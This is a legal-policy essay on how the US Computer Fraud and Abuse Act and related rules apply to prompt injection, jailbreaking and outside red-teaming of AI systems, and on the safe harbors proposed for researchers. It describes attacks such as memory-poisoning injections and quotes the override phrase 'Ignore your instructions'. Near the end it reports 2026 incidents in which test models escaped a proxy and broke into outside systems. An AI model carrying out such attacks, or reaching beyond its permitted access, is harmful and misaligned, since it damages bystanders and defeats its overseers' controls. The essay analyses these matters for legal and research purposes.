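Albert and colleagues cite the WhatsApp article but do not apply this test to chatbots. Under the test, a filter that stops a model from repeating people's private data would look like an access barrier, and a filter that stops it from writing insults would look like a rule about the product's conduct. That distinction seems sounder than one between parts of a neural network. But it would not protect all good-faith research, because testers have good reason to probe the filters that guard private data, and good motives are no defense if the access was unauthorized and intentional.

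A federal judge in California found NSO liable to WhatsApp in late 2024, and damages and a permanent injunction followed in 2025. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) reports that NSO has appealed. The result is consistent with Penney and Schneier's view that WhatsApp had a valid claim, but it only weakly supports their theory. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Says NSO Group Violated CFAA* attributes the win largely to NSO's refusal to hand over its source code, which left WhatsApp's allegations unrebutted.

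### Damage and other users

Since disclosure alone is not damage, the damage provision matters mainly for prompts that change what a system does. Such a prompt probably counts as a transmission. One federal court defined what the provision covers as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something", though the Seventh Circuit has doubted whether the statute should reach every keystroke that gives a computer a command. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the prompt causes damage. In *Pulte Homes*, the Sixth Circuit held that a union had damaged a company's systems with a campaign of calls and emails that reduced the company's ability to send and receive its own. Drawing on such cases, Albert and colleagues conclude that an injection causes damage if it disrupts the service for any other user, even briefly. Corrupting a model's behavior is more likely to count if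 the change lasts or reaches other users. Repurposing a model could count if other users are affected.

On this approach, getting an image classifier to count squares is probably not damage, because no other customer is affected. The 2020 analysis classed it as damage. Most red-team prompts are probably not damage either, because their effects end with the conversation. The new approach is an improvement, although Albert and colleagues do not mention that they have changed position.

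It is still an inference from the case law, because the statute refers to "any impairment" and does not mention other users. *Pulte Homes* also defined integrity as, among other things, an "uncorrupted condition", and a prosecutor could argue that a chatbot tricked into ignoring its instructions is no longer in that condition. Some attacks also have lasting effects without spreading to other users. Researchers have used prompt injection to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that keep it from working. A tester who does this in a private test account causes a lasting effect that only the tester suffers, and the 2024 paper gives no clear answer on whether that counts. It may also be hard to prove that a particular prompt caused a model's behavior, since models sometimes develop behavior that their makers did not expect.

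The paper overstates the reach of section 1030(a)(5)(C) because it paraphrases the provision loosely. It suggests that an intruder could be liable for retrieving training data if the developer then had to pay for new security or compensate the people in the data. The statute also requires damage, so those costs alone are not enough.

Costs matter for the $5,000 threshold in civil suits. The Supreme Court indicated in *Van Buren* that only loss from technological harm counts, so a provider whose model still works perfectly after a leak may struggle to show any. But in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the trial judge counted the hours employees spent building tools to detect and block Perplexity's assistant. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on that point. If other courts accept such costs, a large company could reach $5,000 quickly.

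### Attacks through an innocent user

In an indirect injection, the person whose chatbot reads the poisoned page is usually innocent. The access provision requires intentional access, but this user intends nothing wrong and the attacker may never access the system. According to Cornell Policy Review, this leaves a gap, because the attacker plants text in their own material and the AI agent passes every access check with valid credentials. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorized access.

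The Amazon ruling makes that gap easier to see. Judge Smith wrote that the CFAA punishes access by a person, and that the assistant is only a tool its user employs to access Amazon. By that logic, if a shopper's assistant follows instructions on a malicious web page, the shopper has accessed the shop, not the page's author. But the panel left open whether a company might control an assistant so closely that the company itself gains access. An attacker who has taken over someone's assistant could have that kind of control.

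Albert and colleagues consider a similar argument about attackers who plant malicious prompts in data they know a developer will use for training. Under this argument, a court might treat the innocent party, or the training process itself, as the attacker's instrument. Albert and colleagues call the theory novel and doubt that courts would accept it.

They also see a reason to limit liability under the damage provision, since the innocent user is arguably the one who transmits the malicious text. This argument is less convincing, because the provision covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a transmission, and that describes fairly well an attacker who plants text and waits for someone to trigger it. Proving that the attacker intended the damage is harder. A careful tester can avoid most of these problems by planting the text on a private page and having their own assistant read it, but then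 the tester is also the user, and the questions about direct injection apply again.

### The free-speech defense

Many prompts are plain English, so a defendant might argue that punishing their use violates the First Amendment. Courts have held that the amendment protects source code, but they allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. Albert and colleagues think a court would probably apply at least intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. They doubt that a damage claim over a sentence such as "Ignore your instructions" would survive. A court could avoid the constitutional problem by reading the statute more narrowly.

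The closest precedent they found is *MBTA v. Anderson*, which they date to 2013, although the hearing they cite was in August 2008. MIT students planned a talk at the DEFCON hacker conference about how to ride Boston's subway for free. The transit authority sued, claiming that the talk would transmit information that could damage its computers. The judge said at the hearing that this was probably not the correct reading of the law, partly because the word "information" appears alongside the more technical words "program", "code" and "command". The case settled without a written opinion.

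This defense helps prompt injectors less than it seems to. The students planned to speak to people, whereas a prompt goes to a computer to make it act. Albert and colleagues themselves cite a Second Circuit decision suggesting that instructions meant to be obeyed mechanically may have no constitutional protection. The defense also concerns the damage provision, which a tester who only retrieves information probably does not violate anyway. It offers little protection under the access provision, where that tester faces more risk.

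### Prompts in court

In 2024 OpenAI asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, saying that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI was not suing under the CFAA, but Albert and colleagues cite the episode as a sign of how AI companies may treat researchers.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service that answers medical questions, brought a CFAA claim against a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts. In its complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) alleged dozens of prompt injection attacks intended to extract trade secrets, and described them as a form of cyberattack. It also sued under copyright law and for breach of contract and unfair competition. Pathway moved to dismiss. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity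 Used Prompt Injection*, Pathway's lawyers said that its app came first and that OpenEvidence had opened accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretenses.

Even a ruling in OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway might not have settled much about prompts. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and impersonating a medical provider in Florida to get past a restriction on non-medical use. A judge could have found unauthorized access on that basis without deciding whether an honest subscriber may enter the same prompts.

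The court never got that far, because OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 after Doximity bought Pathway. OpenEvidence had sued Doximity, a telehealth company, over similar allegations in June 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in another of its suits. It settled a third case, against Veracity Health, soon afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). That left the Doximity case, which Doximity had asked the judge to dismiss in September 2025, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. No court appears to have decided yet whether a permitted user can violate the CFAA through prompts alone.

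## Exemptions and safe harbors for outside testers of AI

Courts have not settled how far the CFAA applies to prompts, so testers depend on promises that nobody will use the law against them. Prosecutors have made one such promise, copyright officials have offered an opinion, and companies have begun to make their own promises, but each covers only part of what a tester does.

### What prosecutors have promised

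In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The instruction was still in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors in May 2026. To qualify, the tester must be looking solely for "a security flaw or vulnerability", take care to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make that kind of product safer. A person who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

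Testing a lending model for racial bias is not a search for a security flaw in the ordinary sense. Testing for harmful output comes closer when the output appears only after a jailbreak, because the tester has then defeated a safeguard. HackerOne, which runs programs through which firms reward outsiders for reporting flaws, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. In January 2026 its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, still said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

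Bias testers may seldom need the research exception, though. The department also limits charges of exceeding authorized access to cases where code or configuration divides a computer into separate areas, and it rules out charges based only on violating the terms of a web service open to the public. For federal prosecutions involving public chatbots, this largely answers a question the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*, whether a contract alone can make part of a computer off limits. Someone who asks a public chatbot a thousand questions about loan applicants of different races has not entered a restricted area, even if the terms forbid such testing.

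These limits do not apply to section 1030(a)(5)(A), the damage provision. A bias tester accused of disrupting a service would have to rely on the research exception, which may not cover bias. The limits also stop protecting testers once a company expressly withdraws permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the tester receives and understands. The Ninth Circuit applies a similar rule in civil suits. *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), a briefing by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticizes that court for letting owners of sites that are not fully public invoke the CFAA after notifying a user personally. Most leading chatbots require an account, so that rule could apply to them.

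Defendants cannot enforce the policy in court. It also does not affect civil CFAA suits or state computer-crime laws, as the law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*.

### The refused copyright exemption

Since 2015, security researchers have had an exemption from Section 1201's ban on bypassing copyright locks. AI researchers petitioned for a similar one covering tests for bias, harmful output and other failures that are not security flaws. A group of academics supported the petition, as did HackerOne and an industry group, the Hacking Policy Council. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office calling for protection. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused the exemption on October 28, 2024.

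Cohen, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, gives two reasons for the refusal. The petitioners had not produced enough evidence that Section 1201 significantly deterred AI testing, and many of the techniques they wanted to protect do not bypass a copyright lock. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office concluded that the section does not cover four common techniques: jailbreak prompts, prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send queries.

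HackerOne's own account supports the finding about evidence. It complained that AI companies block or ban researchers, who then have to open new accounts, and an exemption would not have stopped the bans. The security researchers Park and Thomas later interviewed also named contract law as a concern far more often than the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. But those researchers already had an exemption, which may be why the act worried them less.

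The office's opinion is useful to testers but narrow. A company that threatens to sue under Section 1201 over a jailbreak now has a weak case. The opinion doesn't help someone who breaks encryption to study a model's bias, although someone who breaks the same encryption to find a security flaw might be exempt. It also doesn't cover other laws. Opening a new account after a ban may not bypass a copyright lock, but under the CFAA the ban could count as withdrawn permission, which makes opening the account one of the riskier things a tester can do. Researchers can ask for an exemption again in the next round, due in 2027, but they will need better evidence that Section 1201 deters their work.

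### What companies could promise

An AI company can end an outside research project without suing, by closing the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

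The 23 researchers therefore asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, give up claims under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would offer independent review, appeals and reinstatement. Both would cover any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, including biased and abusive output.

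In return, testers would have to stay within the agreed scope, avoid disrupting systems, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If a test exposed other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. That duty suits a website with a leaking database better than a language model, because a researcher measuring how much private training data a model has memorized needs many examples but would have to stop at the first one.

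Longpre and colleagues focus mainly on who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision, so researchers with embarrassing findings, who are the most likely to need protection, could not be sure of getting it.

According to Longpre and colleagues, a company's promise would protect researchers from civil liability but not criminal liability. This seems to understate the promise's effect on the CFAA's access offenses, which depend on a lack of authorization. The system's owner normally grants authorization, so a defendant could cite the promise as authorization. Longpre and colleagues are right about other crimes. For example, generating some kinds of sexual imagery can be illegal whatever the company has agreed to.

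The evidence behind the proposal is informal. It comes from the group's own experience and conversations with colleagues, and the group acknowledges that this leaves out people who never started such research. A more telling observation is that much of the research had concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and test without risking account suspension, and on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear.

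Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar wanted both safe harbors and an amended CFAA in 2024, with good reason. A company can promise a safe harbor in a day, but it can also narrow or withdraw that promise, and a company with something to hide may never make one. Only legislation would protect people who test that company's systems.

HackerOne launched its own framework, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. They can show a banner on their HackerOne profile. Johnson, who reported the launch, names no adopters.

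| Protection | Whom it binds | Testing it covers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutors, though defendants cannot enforce it | Good-faith research into security flaws | Civil suits, state law and probably some tests for bias or harmful output |
| Copyright Office's opinion, 2024 | No company; courts may give it weight | Four common techniques, for Section 1201 only | The CFAA, contract claims and breaking encryption for non-security research |
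| Legal safe harbor proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Each company that adopts it | Any behavior the usage policy forbids | Account closure, other people's claims and some crimes |
| Technical safe harbor proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Each company that adopts it | The same | Lawsuits |
| HackerOne framework, 2026 | Each company that adopts it | Good-faith AI research, including safety research | Other people's claims, though the company promises support |

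Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, still controlled outside testing more tightly in January 2026. OpenAI selected a network of outside red teamers through applications and commissioned their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. It also took applications for a separate research program on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy covered testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and allowed only the steps needed to prove that one existed. Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish but asked to coordinate the timing. A vetted program removes most of the legal risk for the researchers it admits, but it also lets the company choose who examines its systems.

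### Misuse and harm to bystanders

Longpre and colleagues argue that a criminal caught jailbreaking a model could not gain protection under their safe harbor by falsely claiming to be a researcher. Protection would depend on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, and anyone who broke the reporting rules or the law would lose it.

This works well for lawsuits, because a company can wait for the facts before it sues, but less well for account suspensions. A company that sees someone extracting dangerous instructions has to decide at once whether to cut them off, and an appeal a month later cannot undo the harm. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is difficult to tell researchers from attackers. One of their proposals is for universities or nonprofits to vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their access keys. That would be safer, but it would exclude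 independent testers with no institution, who already had the least success asking companies for permission.

A vendor also cannot waive the claims of bystanders. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that testing can affect bystanders, though both involved developers testing their own models. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, in a test environment whose only outside link ran through a proxy. The models found a flaw in the proxy, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they took about 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then disclosed that a configuration error had led its models to enter the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed.

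In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see a plausible case of recklessness under section 1030(a)(5)(B) against a company that disables safeguards on a capable model while leaving it connected to outside networks. Victims could also sue. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must be intentional, which would be difficult to show because OpenAI had tried to isolate its models and Anthropic's models had instructions saying they had no internet access.

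The precedents in the article do not close that gap. Robert Morris, whose conviction an appeals court upheld in 1991, had released a program that copied itself onto other people's computers, and Porsche had deliberately sent a software update to the car in question. An outsider who tells an AI agent to attack systems on the open internet would resemble Morris much more than OpenAI did. Such a tester might also attract more attention from prosecutors, because a June 2026 executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally.

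Safe harbors withdraw protection from anyone who goes outside the agreed scope, but a tester may learn only afterwards that an AI agent has done so. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that established practices such as stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach. A safe harbor could require those precautions in advance. Protection would then depend on the care testers took, and bystanders would keep their right to sue.

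### What legislators have proposed

State lawmakers have concentrated on developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review by disclose.io, covers ten bills in seven states. Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offense or a safe harbor for researchers. The review is about people who use a model to test other systems, not people who test the model itself, and it raises the concern that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse ambiguous requests, including those from authorized testers. The same duty might also make developers quicker to suspend accounts that appear to be attacking the model, though the review does not argue this.

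Connecticut's law comes closest to a useful model. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization, so it does not cover authorized tests. But according to the review, this definition does not stop a developer from treating such a test as misuse.

Much of the legislative interest in Congress is in model copying by distillation. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the House in April, directs the government to identify foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks". The term covers unauthorized copying that gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaches terms that specifically forbid using a model's answers to train another. The only exclusion is for training that the terms or the owner permit.

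This would again make federal law's definition of an attack depend on a company's terms, which was the 2020 paper's objection to the broad reading of the CFAA. The bill's penalties apply to foreigners, including those outside rival states. Its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack on an American company's closed model. Read literally, that could include an academic in Toronto who copies a model to show how easily it can be done. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

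A House committee approved the bill 43–0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, a policy institute. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing those from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes no protection for researchers. The bill would not directly threaten them, since the standards are voluntary, but companies could use the institute's definition to decide which accounts to close. The effect on researchers would depend largely on whether the definition distinguishes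 a study of model stealing from a commercial campaign that sends millions of prompts through false accounts.

Developers have had more attention than outside testers. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes a July 2026 bill that would give developers some protection from antitrust law when they share information about threats such as theft and distillation. They would have to notify the Justice Department before acting together and would bear the burden of proof.

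### People who do not want the flaw fixed

All the safe harbors above assume that the tester and the vendor both want the system to work better. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Penney wrote with Albert and other colleagues, defends some attackers who want it to fail. A photographer at a protest might alter pictures before posting them so that facial-recognition software cannot identify the people in them. Protesters might wear masks, patterned clothing or 3D-printed glasses for the same reason.

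The paper describes how a hypothetical surveillance state would respond. The state trains its system to see past masks, so the protesters switch to patterned clothing. It hardens the system against the clothing, and they switch to the glasses. Eventually it gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. A duty to report flaws to the vendor would speed this up, because the protesters would have to tell the vendor about each method it needs to defeat. Keeping the reports confidential for 90 days would not help, since the protesters need to keep their methods secret from the vendor itself.

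Protesters and photographers may not need a safe harbor from the CFAA. The 2020 analysis found no violation when a paying customer fooled an image classifier, and they do not even have an account. Someone who wants to know whether a facial-recognition company trained its system on their photograph is in a harder position, because they have to query the system. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose might cover the queries, but the vendor could respond to the person's report by blocking the technique, which would prevent anyone else from checking. If the person wanted evidence for a lawsuit, the Justice Department's exception would probably not apply, because they would not be testing solely to find or fix a security flaw.

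Albert and colleagues looked to the vendors instead. They wanted companies to turn away customers with poor human-rights records and to refuse to harden systems against people such as protesters. They also proposed features that log how customers use a system and what attacks it faces. Logging attacks could backfire, since a record of attempts to evade recognition would be valuable to the state the protesters are hiding from. They concede that voluntary measures had struggled to stop spyware abuses. Legal protection for these attackers would have to let them keep their methods secret from the vendor, and few vendors are likely to agree to that voluntarily.
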